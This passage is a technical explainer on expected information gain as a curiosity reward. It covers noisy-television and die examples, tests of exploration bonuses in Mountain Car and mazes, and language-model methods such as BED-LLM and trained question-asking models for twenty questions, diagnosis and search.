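Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, plans several steps ahead towards states where it expects its ensemble to disagree. Aubret and colleagues list it among the agents that use a simpler measure, the variance of the networks' predictions. For normally distributed predictions, the formula from the straight-line example shows when this works. If the noise σ² is the same everywhere, a larger variance v always means more information. If the noise varies, the two measures can rank places differently:

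| Place | Variance between predictions, v | Noise, σ² | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Noisy | 4 | 100 | 0.02 |

An agent rewarded for variance prefers the noisy place, although one observation in the quiet place would provide nearly 18 times as much information. The networks' predictions differ more for the noisy place, but each observation there is too unreliable to reduce that difference much.

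### Two kinds of information from a die

Whether an agent ever loses interest in something unpredictable depends on what it seeks information about. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of a fair die. If the agent seeks information about S, the face now showing, it has ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats of uncertainty before it looks at each throw and none afterward. Each new throw makes the last observation out of date, so the agent can keep gaining 1.79 nats per throw indefinitely.

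Suppose instead that S is the bias of the die, meaning the fixed probabilities of its six faces. Write θᵢ for the unknown probability of face i, and pᵢ for the agent's current estimate. The expected information gain is the average KL divergence of θ from p. When the two are close, this is about

½ Σ (average of (θᵢ − pᵢ)²) / pᵢ.

After n throws, the average squared error in pᵢ is about pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Substituting this gives ½ Σ (1 − pᵢ)/n. The six probabilities sum to one, so the sum of (1 − pᵢ) is 5, and the gain from the next throw is about

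5/(2n) nats.

The table compares the two targets for an agent that starts with every possible bias equally likely and has seen each face equally often:

| Throws so far | Gain about the next face | Gain about the bias | 5/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.79 | 0.34 | – |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 60 | 1.79 | 0.037 | 0.042 |
| 600 | 1.79 | 0.0041 | 0.0042 |

If another part of the environment yields 0.01 nats a step, an agent that seeks information about the bias will leave the die after about 250 throws. An agent that seeks information about the face will stay unless something yields more than 1.79 nats a step.

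The total information about the bias has no upper limit, because the bias is a set of continuous quantities that the agent can always measure more precisely. (KL-KSA does have a limit, because its prior has finite entropy.) But the agent's information about the bias grows slowly. Between throws 600 and 6,000, the agent gains less than 6 nats about the bias and nearly 9,700 about the faces.

Rhinehart and colleagues' information-gain agent, which kept its camera on a moving monster, was in the position of an agent watching the faces.

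### The noisy television

A television showing random static is like a die with a vast number of faces. An agent rewarded for prediction error will watch it indefinitely, because its average squared error is

(error in the predicted average)² + variance of the noise,

and learning reduces only the first term. Aubret and colleagues describe experiments by Burda and colleagues in which random noise in a three-dimensional environment attracted such an agent, which then just watched it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish two versions of the problem. The television may already be on, or the agent may hold the remote control and produce noise by pressing a button.

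One well-known fix, the intrinsic curiosity module, measures prediction error only in features that help identify which action the agent took. These features exclude static unrelated to the agent's actions. Aubret and colleagues note that the agent remains sensitive to noise that its own actions produce, so the fix fails when the agent has a remote control.

Exact information gain about the weights deals with both versions. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove that the gain from any given transition goes to zero as data accumulate. The total reward then converges to the task's own reward, so the bonus doesn't permanently distort what the agent learns to do. Their proof requires a prior that gives weight to models close to the truth, which is the same condition MacKay gave.

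An exact learner eventually leaves the television, but how soon depends on how its model describes noise. In the formula for the die, the 5 is the number of independent probabilities the agent has to learn. For a screen with 256 possible pictures, that number is 255, so the information gain takes about 51 times as many observations to fall to the same level. For a real screen, a model with a separate probability for every picture would never finish learning them. A model that treats static as random brightness with an unknown average and spread has only two parameters, and its gain falls roughly as 1/n.

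Caron and colleagues derive a similar warning for models of continuous movement. When the agent has to learn a function of d variables with smoothness α, their guaranteed rate is n^(−1/(2 + d/α)). With two variables and a smoothness of 2, a tenfold fall takes 1,000 times as much data. With 20 variables, it takes a trillion times as much. (The rate assumes that the agent doesn't choose its data, and choosing well may improve it.)

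Approximations can keep an agent watching the screen for other reasons. Suppose two networks train on different samples of static, and each learns to predict only the 128 pictures in its own sample. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 7 bits, and the average of the two predictions has an entropy of 8 bits, so their disagreement is 1 bit. The agent will then watch television rather than pull the lever, which is worth 0.53 bits. With enough data, both networks would assign equal probability to all 256 pictures, and the disagreement would disappear.

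Underestimating the noise also inflates the bonus. Suppose an agent is estimating the average brightness of the screen and assumes a noise variance 100 times too small. The agent then treats each frame as strong evidence and changes its belief too much. By VIME's formula, the average bonus after n frames is 50/n nats instead of 0.5/n. The bonus still fades, but takes 100 times as many frames to reach the same level.

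VIME's division by a typical recent value also cancels any proportional shrinkage shared by all the KL divergences. A source that changes the weights ten times as much as usual therefore keeps earning ten times the usual bonus, even when the agent learns little from any source. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the differences between transitions vanish once the agent has fully learned its model, but this isn't guaranteed if some sources are noisier than others. Belikov describes a similar failure in novelty bonuses, where rescaling within each batch magnifies small differences between episodes that are becoming more alike.

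### Tests from 2025

Caron and colleagues tested ensemble disagreement in a version of Mountain Car with random disturbances. The disturbances were equally strong everywhere in one variant, and stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley in the other. The ensemble first learned from a car that moved at random. Its prediction error and the entropy of its predictions levelled off well above zero, while its disagreement fell towards zero in both variants.

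Their full agent uses the ensemble to imagine the future. It simulates 10 possible trajectories of 100 steps each, adds the expected information gain to the predicted reward at every step, and trains its behaviour on these imagined experiences. They compared it with an otherwise identical agent that used the entropy of the predictions as its bonus, and gave each agent 20 attempts of 1,000 steps:

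| Bonus | Solved, equal noise | Solved, unequal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Entropy of the predictions | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The theory predicts the gap under unequal noise. The gap under equal noise is more surprising, because entropy and information gain should then rank actions in the same order. Caron and colleagues point to errors in the networks' estimates of the noise. The constant part of the entropy may also matter, because it adds a bonus at every step. An attempt ends when the car escapes, so this bonus can give the agent a reason to stay in the valley.

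Planning was at least as important as the choice of bonus. With equal noise, an agent that received the information bonus only for transitions it had experienced never solved the task in 1,000 steps. In simulated mazes, however, planning without the bonus added little, and the large improvement came from combining the two. Only the combined agent steered a four-legged robot, with 27 position features and eight joints to control, to the goal in both a small and a large maze. The agents in the robot task received extra rewards for learning to walk, so the result doesn't show that information gain alone would have been enough.

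Caron and colleagues also compared ways of representing uncertainty in a corridor of 50 states, with a large reward at the far end and a tiny one near the start. Gaussian processes, which give an exact posterior for this kind of prediction but scale badly, did only slightly better than an ensemble. All the planning agents did better than VIME and the intrinsic curiosity module. Planning requires more computation, which is worthwhile when experience in the environment is hard to obtain.

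Hou and colleagues instead rewarded learning progress. One network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the log of that estimated error minus the log of the current error. Random static brings no lasting reward because the error stops falling.

They prove, under simplifying assumptions about noise, that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero only when the gain is zero. They call it a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality doesn't establish monotonicity, because a one-sided bound doesn't guarantee that the transition with the larger reward is the more informative one. The practical advantage is that the agent needs only two networks and no distribution over weights.

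In the simplest test, an image of a 0 always led to the same image, while an image of a 1 led to a random image of another digit. The learning-progress reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The reward from a method that estimates the noise and subtracts it from the prediction error took about 400 steps to fall to zero, and was higher for the random images until then.

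Their own Mountain Car test gave the agent a remote control. Whenever one extra control was above zero, the car froze and the agent saw random numbers. The table shows the percentage of 100 regions that each agent visited, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Variance between networks | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
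| Distance in time from states already seen | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| Prediction error in action-related features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

The last row confirms the weakness of the curiosity module, which was one of the best explorers before it was given a remote control. The ensemble also lost a third of its coverage but still came second under noise, though with five runs, the six-point gap between it and learning progress could easily be chance. Every agent also lost some coverage because the car can't move while the noise is on.

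This result is compatible with Caron and colleagues' success with ensembles. Hou and colleagues' ensemble used the variance between predictions, while Caron and colleagues' used the full difference of entropies, which subtracts the noise. The two Mountain Car tests also used different kinds of noise, so a comparison on the same task would be useful.

In a maze of three rooms with 2,176 reachable states, the agents saw colour images of 160 × 120 pixels. The agent rewarded for learning progress reached an average of about 1,348 states across three conditions, 7.6% more than the next-best method. Without noise, it came slightly behind the method that uses distance in time. It was ahead when one wall showed static (1,434 states) and when standing still brought up a random photograph (1,340). On the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are extremely rare, it made meaningful progress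 within 20 million steps, whereas an agent rewarded for errors in predicting a fixed random network needed about 50 million.

Hou and colleagues consider the more direct estimates of information gain too computationally demanding for visual tasks of this kind, and didn't include VIME among their baselines. So the strongest recent results on large images come from a proxy for information gain that takes less computation, while the closest approximations have mostly succeeded in simulations whose states are short lists of numbers.

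### Getting an agent to move on

The most direct remedy for an agent that won't leave the die is to reward information about parameters instead of changing states. Belikov calls the problem "camping on a toy" and thinks it probably can't be solved within the agent for any information-based reward. That seems too strong for fixed parameters, since the agent learns less and less about the die's bias over time. His claim is more convincing for agents that must track a changing world and can't drop current states from their objective.

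Belikov's main proposal is to change the environment so that camping becomes unsustainable. Every action would use energy, and an agent with little energy would move more weakly and less predictably, so it would have to leave its toy to find food. He develops the proposal for agents that maximise empowerment, which have a direct reason to keep their energy up because erratic movement reduces their control over what happens next. An agent that seeks information about its current state might respond differently, because erratic movement would make its own position harder to predict and therefore more informative to observe. It could also return to the die as soon as it had eaten.

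Other agents might help by disturbing the toy or competing for it, though Belikov notes that they could also divide the toys among themselves and each stay with their own undisturbed. He also suggests combining objectives so that, for example, a reward for visiting varied states offsets the incentive to stay with a single source. As of September 2026, these were still proposals. The planned tests would put agents in a world of predators and prey with a controllable toy or a noisy television, and measure how long the agents spend on the toy or television.

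A designer can also reduce η over time, which ends the camping on a schedule whether or not the agent has finished learning. This works badly if the environment changes. Suppose someone replaces the die after every 60 throws with another of unknown bias and tells the agent. With each replacement, the expected gain from a throw jumps from 0.037 nats back to 0.34. An agent with a constant η would return to study the new die, while one whose η had fallen to nearly zero would ignore it.

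## Language models that choose questions by expected information gain

To compute information gain, an agent needs a set of hypotheses and the probability of each observation under each hypothesis. A large language model can provide both, because it can list the objects that fit a set of clues and predict how a question would be answered for each object. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses these abilities to choose questions in a conversation. The actions are questions, the observations O are the answers, and the internal state S is a hypothesis about what the other party has in mind, such as a hidden animal or a person's taste in films.

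Language models often ask sensible questions when they need only one, but they are much worse at adapting later questions to the answers they have received. Choudhury and colleagues try to fix this weakness.

### Sixteen objects and a yes/no question

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. Suppose 16 objects are equally likely, so the questioner starts with 4 bits of uncertainty. A question that splits them into eight "yes" and eight "no" leaves eight candidates whatever the answer. The remaining uncertainty is 3 bits, so the question yields 1 bit of information.

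A question that names a single object ("Is it a teapot?") identifies the object with probability 1/16. Otherwise 15 candidates remain, so the expected uncertainty after the answer is 15/16 × log₂ 15, or 3.66 bits, and the question yields only 0.34 bits. Four questions that each halve the candidates always identify the object, while naming objects one at a time takes 8.4 questions on average.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, prove that, in general, a question leaves the least expected entropy when its answers split the candidates into equal groups. The expected remaining entropy is Σ (nₐ/n) log nₐ, where nₐ is the number of the n candidates left after answer a. Questions with more possible answers can yield more information. "Which of these 16 objects is it?" yields all 4 bits at once, but the other player has to read the whole list. For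 this reason, Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract a penalty for the effort of answering from each question's score.

Their proof assumes that the candidates are equally likely and that each one determines the answer. Neither assumption is safe with a language model.

### One turn of the game

For each question, BED-LLM goes through five steps:

1. The model lists objects that fit the answers so far, with instructions to vary the list.
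2. The model checks each object against every earlier question. The program discards an object if the model gives the actual answer a probability below 0.2. Survivors from the previous turn stay on the list, and the program aims for at least 15 objects.
3. The model proposes 15 questions that should split the list fairly evenly.
4. For each question, the model predicts the answer for every object, as a set of probabilities. The program averages these predictions, takes the entropy of the average, and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions.
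5. The program asks the question with the highest score and records the reply.

Step 4 avoids the nested sampling that makes other estimates slow, because a reply has only a few possible values. A short list of objects can also be enough to rank the questions. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, five candidate questions ranked the same with 10 objects on the list as with 85.

The check in step 2 is necessary because models propose names that contradict earlier answers. After being told that a person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks in its list of 15. Models also concentrate their guesses on a few famous names. In another game, Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 independent guesses after two questions, and a handful of people, including Vincent van Gogh, accounted for most of them. BED-LLM therefore gives every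 name that passes the check the same weight, regardless of how likely the model is to guess it.

Equal weights are a crude substitute for Bayes' rule. Suppose the actual answer was certain for one object and had a probability of 0.25 for another. Bayes' rule would cut the second object's weight to a quarter of the first's, but BED-LLM weights them equally because 0.25 is above the threshold.

### Uncertain answers that teach nothing

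Many questions don't have a fixed answer for each object. If the hidden object is an animal, "Is it cute?" could get a yes or a no for the same animal. If the reply is a coin toss whatever the animal, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as for an 8–8 split. But all of that entropy is noise, so the question gives no information about which animal is hidden.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which the questioner already knows that the hidden person is a man born in the 20th century. Their figures, in bits, are made up for the purpose:

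| Question | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if the person were known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal scores nearly as well as the one about Europe when only the entropy of the answer is counted. Several earlier methods for language models scored questions this way because they assumed that each hypothesis determines the answer. Subtracting the noise requires no further calls to the model, since both columns are computed from the same predictions.

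The answer to a question can also be uncertain because the question is about something unrelated to the task. Users asked for their favourite ice cream would give varied answers, but none of them would help to recommend a film.

### Beliefs that don't fit together

The formulas H(O) − H(O|S) and H(S) − H(S|O) give the same mutual information as long as all the entropies come from one joint distribution. A language model's predictions generally don't form a single joint distribution, because the distribution depends on whether the program prompts for the hypothesis or the answer first.

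Suppose only a dog and a lizard remain, and the candidate question is "Is it furry?" The program can give each animal a probability of 0.5 and use the model to predict the answer for each. If the model predicts "yes" with probability 0.95 for the dog and 0.05 for the lizard, the question's expected information gain is 0.71 bits.

The program can also start by having the model predict the answer without knowing the animal. The model might give "yes" a probability of 0.8, then name the dog with probability 0.9 after a "yes" and 0.4 after a "no". The dog's prior probability is then 0.8, and the question's expected information gain is only 0.15 bits. Each result is correct for its own joint distribution. If the program took H(S) from the first set of numbers and H(S|O) from the second, it would get 0.43 bits, which is wrong for both distributions.

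BED-LLM starts from the hypotheses and computes H(O) − H(O|S). The main reason is that the program has to rely on the model's probabilities for whichever comes second, the answer or the hypothesis, and choosing between "yes" and "no" is much simpler than choosing among all possible objects. When the hypothesis is a paragraph about somebody's taste in films, the model's entropy over hypotheses partly measures how many ways there are to word the paragraph. Starting from the hypotheses also lets the program filter and weight them. If it started from the answers, its belief about the object would depend on which question it was considering, even before asking it.

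Choudhury and colleagues would choose the other order if the hypotheses were few and the answers were free text. They also warn that S must be chosen carefully. If a user wants code, for example, two very different programs may do the same thing, so uncertainty about the code's output is more meaningful than uncertainty about its text.

The score in step 4 assumes that the program will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but the program instead asks the model for a new list and filters it. Choudhury and colleagues argue that the filter and the retained survivors bring this close to a Bayesian update, but the score is still the expected gain from an exact one.

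### How much the calculation helps

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B. Each played 100 games in each of three categories, without seeing the list of possible targets. A second language model gave the answers. A game counted as a success if the questioner's best guess after 20 questions was right. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over the six models:

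| How the questioner chose | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 85.5 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| Highest answer entropy | 76.2 | 54.7 | 42.0 |
| Most even split, treating answers as certain | 74.5 | 52.2 | 39.7 |
| Information gain, starting from the answers | 60.5 | 38.7 | 27.5 |
| Model picks from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 50.2 | 35.3 | 30.2 |
| Model reasons in writing, then asks | 43.7 | 41.2 | 33.7 |
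| Model asks directly | 35.8 | 28.2 | 27.0 |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 33.3 | 29.3 | 17.8 |

BED-LLM performed best for every model in every category. Subtracting the noise improved results by about 13 percentage points on average, even though most questions in the game have fairly clear answers. The filter mattered more. Without it, the full calculation did slightly worse overall than letting the model choose questions freely, because the program chose good questions for the wrong list of candidates.

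Qwen2.5-72B took 26 minutes to play the 100 animal games when asking directly, and two and a half hours with BED-LLM. Starting from the answers took 41 hours, because the model had to score the full text of each hypothesis after each possible reply.

The film test had a vaguer target. Choudhury and colleagues turned the ratings of 200 real users into written profiles, and a language model played each user. The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from direct prompting, while choosing questions by answer entropy alone brought no improvement. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. This is encouraging for use with people, who won't answer as the questioner's model predicts, but the test used only simulated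 users.

All six models date from 2024. Stronger models may ask better questions unaided, and so gain less from the calculation.

### Training the habit into the model

BED-LLM repeats its whole calculation at every turn. In 2026, three groups instead trained models to ask informative questions without this step, which moves the computation into training. Statisticians call this amortisation.

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play twenty questions. The model generates several possible questions from the same point in a game, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score includes the expected information gain, estimated as in BED-LLM from the model's own hypotheses and predictions. It also adds 5 points for naming the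 target within three questions and subtracts 1 for each question that doesn't name it. For the first half of the run, the model trained only on the game's outcome, because at first it rarely made a specific guess.

They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion weights, on 20 categories of object and tested them on two others. The table shows the percentage of games won:

| Model | Category | Untrained | Trained | BED-LLM |
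|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7 billion | Plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | Animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14 billion | Plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

The trained models played 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the information reward, because Hartmann and colleagues leave it to future work to separate its effect from that of the reward for winning. BED-LLM also did worse in their tests than in the original ones, and in one case did worse than the untrained model. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation and their questioner had to name the target during the game.

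In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) changed where the beliefs come from. Their reward uses a fixed list of 200 equally likely animals, and a larger model, GPT-5, supplies the probability of each answer. The model in training, a small version of Gemma 4, writes out its reasoning before each question, and the information reward applies to both the reasoning and the question. After training, the model no longer needs the list or GPT-5.

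This model won more games than BED-LLM in most categories and took 39 seconds per game, compared with BED-LLM's 40 minutes. The written reasoning helped only when combined with training. Turning it on in the untrained model lowered the success rate in every category, and training without it raised the rate on animals but lowered it on plants. Rewarding the expected gain, rather than the gain from the answer received, raised the success rate on animals from 34.0% to 43.3% but lowered it on celebrities from 23.3% to 17.3%.

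Both groups mainly rewarded the information from a single question. This short-sightedness also slows an infotaxis searcher, and Kriz and colleagues designed a task to expose it. One of 32 diseases is present, and only 8 of 24 medical tests are informative in any given case. A further test shows which 8, but gives no information about the disease. A model trained to look one step ahead did not choose that test and identified the disease in 30.2% of cases after five tests. A model trained to look two steps ahead chose it first and identified the disease in 75.0% of cases. Each figure comes from a single training run. In twenty questions, looking further ahead helped only slightly.

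### Copying a Bayesian teacher

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, used imitation instead of a reward. Their teacher is an ordinary program that keeps an explicit belief and asks the question with the highest expected gain. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on records of the teacher at work in three puzzles:

- In the circuit puzzle, the player works out three hidden logic circuits by testing 18 of 24 possible inputs.
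- In the film puzzle, the player compares pairs of films for a simulated user ten times, then recommends one of 40 others.
- In the word puzzle, the player finds a secret word in a list of 40, with feedback on each letter of each guess.

The model's success rate on circuits rose from 0 to 92.7%. The trained model got 97.4% of individual circuits right, compared with 39.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the benchmark's published results. In the word puzzle, the average number of guesses fell from 32 to 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the teacher.

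Li and colleagues also compared students trained to copy only the teacher's questions and final decisions with students trained to write down its beliefs too, such as the list of words still possible. On circuits, writing the beliefs made almost no difference, because the replies already give most of the answer. On films, it raised the rate of finding the user's best film from 8.5% to 34.5%. The students that copied only actions had gathered much of the necessary information, but usually couldn't use the ten comparisons to identify the best film.

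The choice of questions also mattered. When students copied only the teacher's actions, those taught by a teacher that asked random questions solved 50% of circuits, compared with 92% for those taught by the information-seeking teacher. A more exact teacher, which applied Bayes' rule without approximation, produced students that solved only 64%. They asked good questions but made more mistakes in the final answer.

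### Does the skill transfer?

The three groups reach different conclusions about how their models perform on new tasks. Hartmann and colleagues tested their twenty-questions models on MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient and then answers a multiple-choice question. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and it committed to fewer wrong answers. The larger model's accuracy was almost unchanged (54.1% to 54.2%), and it became slightly more overconfident.

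Kriz and colleagues report larger gains on MediQ, using a separate model that they trained on a medical version of twenty questions instead of on animals. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin diseases that weren't on the training list, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties outside the training. These are differences of four cases out of 95 and five out of 92, so chance could account for much of them. GPT-5 made every diagnosis from the transcript, so any real gain must come from better questions.

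Li and colleagues found no transfer when they trained student models on two of their three puzzles and tested them on the third. They tried all three combinations. The students never did better than the untrained model, and in one combination they did worse. They also did not learn to rank questions by expected information gain in the unfamiliar puzzle.

These results are less contradictory than they look. A model that moves from animals to plants, or from a guessing game about diseases to a patient interview, still asks questions in ordinary language about subjects covered in its pretraining. The move from logic circuits to films changes the questions, the answers and the calculation that connects them. The evidence supports some transfer between subjects within one kind of conversation, but not a general information-seeking skill. Two groups also trained with rewards and the third with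 imitation, so a fair comparison would give all three training methods the same tests.

### Paying a search agent for certainty

An agent that looks things up must similarly choose its search queries. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) wanted to reward each search as well as the final answer. The internal state S is the correct answer, whatever its wording. To measure the agent's belief, they sample 12 answers from the model and group those that mean the same thing, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one. They do this with and without the retrieved text.

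The natural reward is the fall in entropy between the two. Hu and colleagues point out that this can reward the agent for becoming confident in a wrong answer. The following table shows four cases, each with two possible answers. The last column is the change in the log probability of the correct answer. Entropy and log probability are in bits.

| What the text does | Belief in the correct answer | Fall in entropy | Gain for the correct answer |
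|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the truth | 0.5 → 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Misleads an undecided agent | 0.5 → 0.05 | 0.71 | −3.32 |
| Misleads a well-informed agent | 0.9 → 0.5 | −0.53 | −0.85 |
| Corrects a mistaken agent | 0.1 → 0.5 | −0.53 | 2.32 |

In the third row, misleading text raises the agent's uncertainty. Hu and colleagues note that this can happen because language models aren't perfect Bayesian reasoners, and they regard the negative reward as a useful penalty for a confusing search. But even a perfect reasoner's entropy can rise after a single observation, as it did when the valve sensor read "shut". In the fourth row, text that greatly helped the agent gets the same penalty, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is true.

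Hu and colleagues therefore use the last column as a training reward, averaged over the agent's searches, and add a point if the final answer is exactly correct. This search reward averages out to the mutual information when the agent's beliefs match how often each answer is true. Even if they don't match, the reward is higher for text that moves the agent towards the truth.

They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of factual questions. The smaller model averaged 34.6% with the information reward at a weight of 0.6, and 29.9% without the reward. Other weights gave between 30.4% and 32.7% with no clear trend, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The larger model averaged 39.1%, against 36.9% for the best competing method.

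Rewarding searches one at a time can also undervalue early searches. To say where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed, the agent has to learn that the band was Buzzcocks and that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. Hu and colleagues found that the two texts containing these facts gave more information together than the sum of what each gave alone. A search that finds only the first text may therefore earn little reward, even though the second search depends on it.

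### Guarding against misplaced certainty

Hu and colleagues' safeguard needs the correct answer, which is available in training but not when someone uses the agent. A questioner that relies on its own beliefs can also go wrong before it hears any reply, because if it is sure of something false, it expects to learn nothing by checking. For example, if all 15 people on BED-LLM's list are European, asking whether the person is European scores zero, even when the true answer is "no".

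BED-LLM's main protections are equal weights and instructions to vary the list, which stop one famous name from crowding out the other candidates. When a single candidate remains, the program asks about it by name, and if the answer is "no", the model looks for others. All this depends on accurate replies, because one wrong answer is likely to make the filter discard the true object, and discard it again whenever the model suggests it.

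Training on the model's own beliefs adds another risk. Hartmann and colleagues calculate the information reward from the predictions of the model they are training, so the reward could in principle rise because those predictions become more definite, even if the questions don't improve. They also reward the model for naming the target, which limits this risk because a separate model judges the guess. Kriz and colleagues remove the risk by keeping the hypotheses and predictions outside the model.

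An outside set of beliefs can still be wrong. Kriz and colleagues trained one model with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals, and told both that the category was animals. When the list contains only mammals, "Is it a mammal?" has zero expected information gain, though it is an excellent first question for animals in general. The first model won 41.3% of its animal games and the second won 16.7%. The second did worse even when the target was a mammal.

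Li and colleagues checked their teacher's beliefs against exact Bayesian updating in the circuit and word puzzles, where the teacher can list every possibility. In the film puzzle, where it keeps only an approximate belief about the user's tastes, they compared that belief with a closer approximation. The teacher's students still sometimes make mistakes. In 9 of 400 word games, the best-informed student never found the word. In seven of those, it had accidentally dropped the secret word from its written list, and it then repeated one guess until its 40 attempts ran out. The teacher never makes this mistake, so the training records contain no example of recovering from it. The list also doesn't record how confident the student is in each deletion, and Li and colleagues suggest adding this as a possible remedy.
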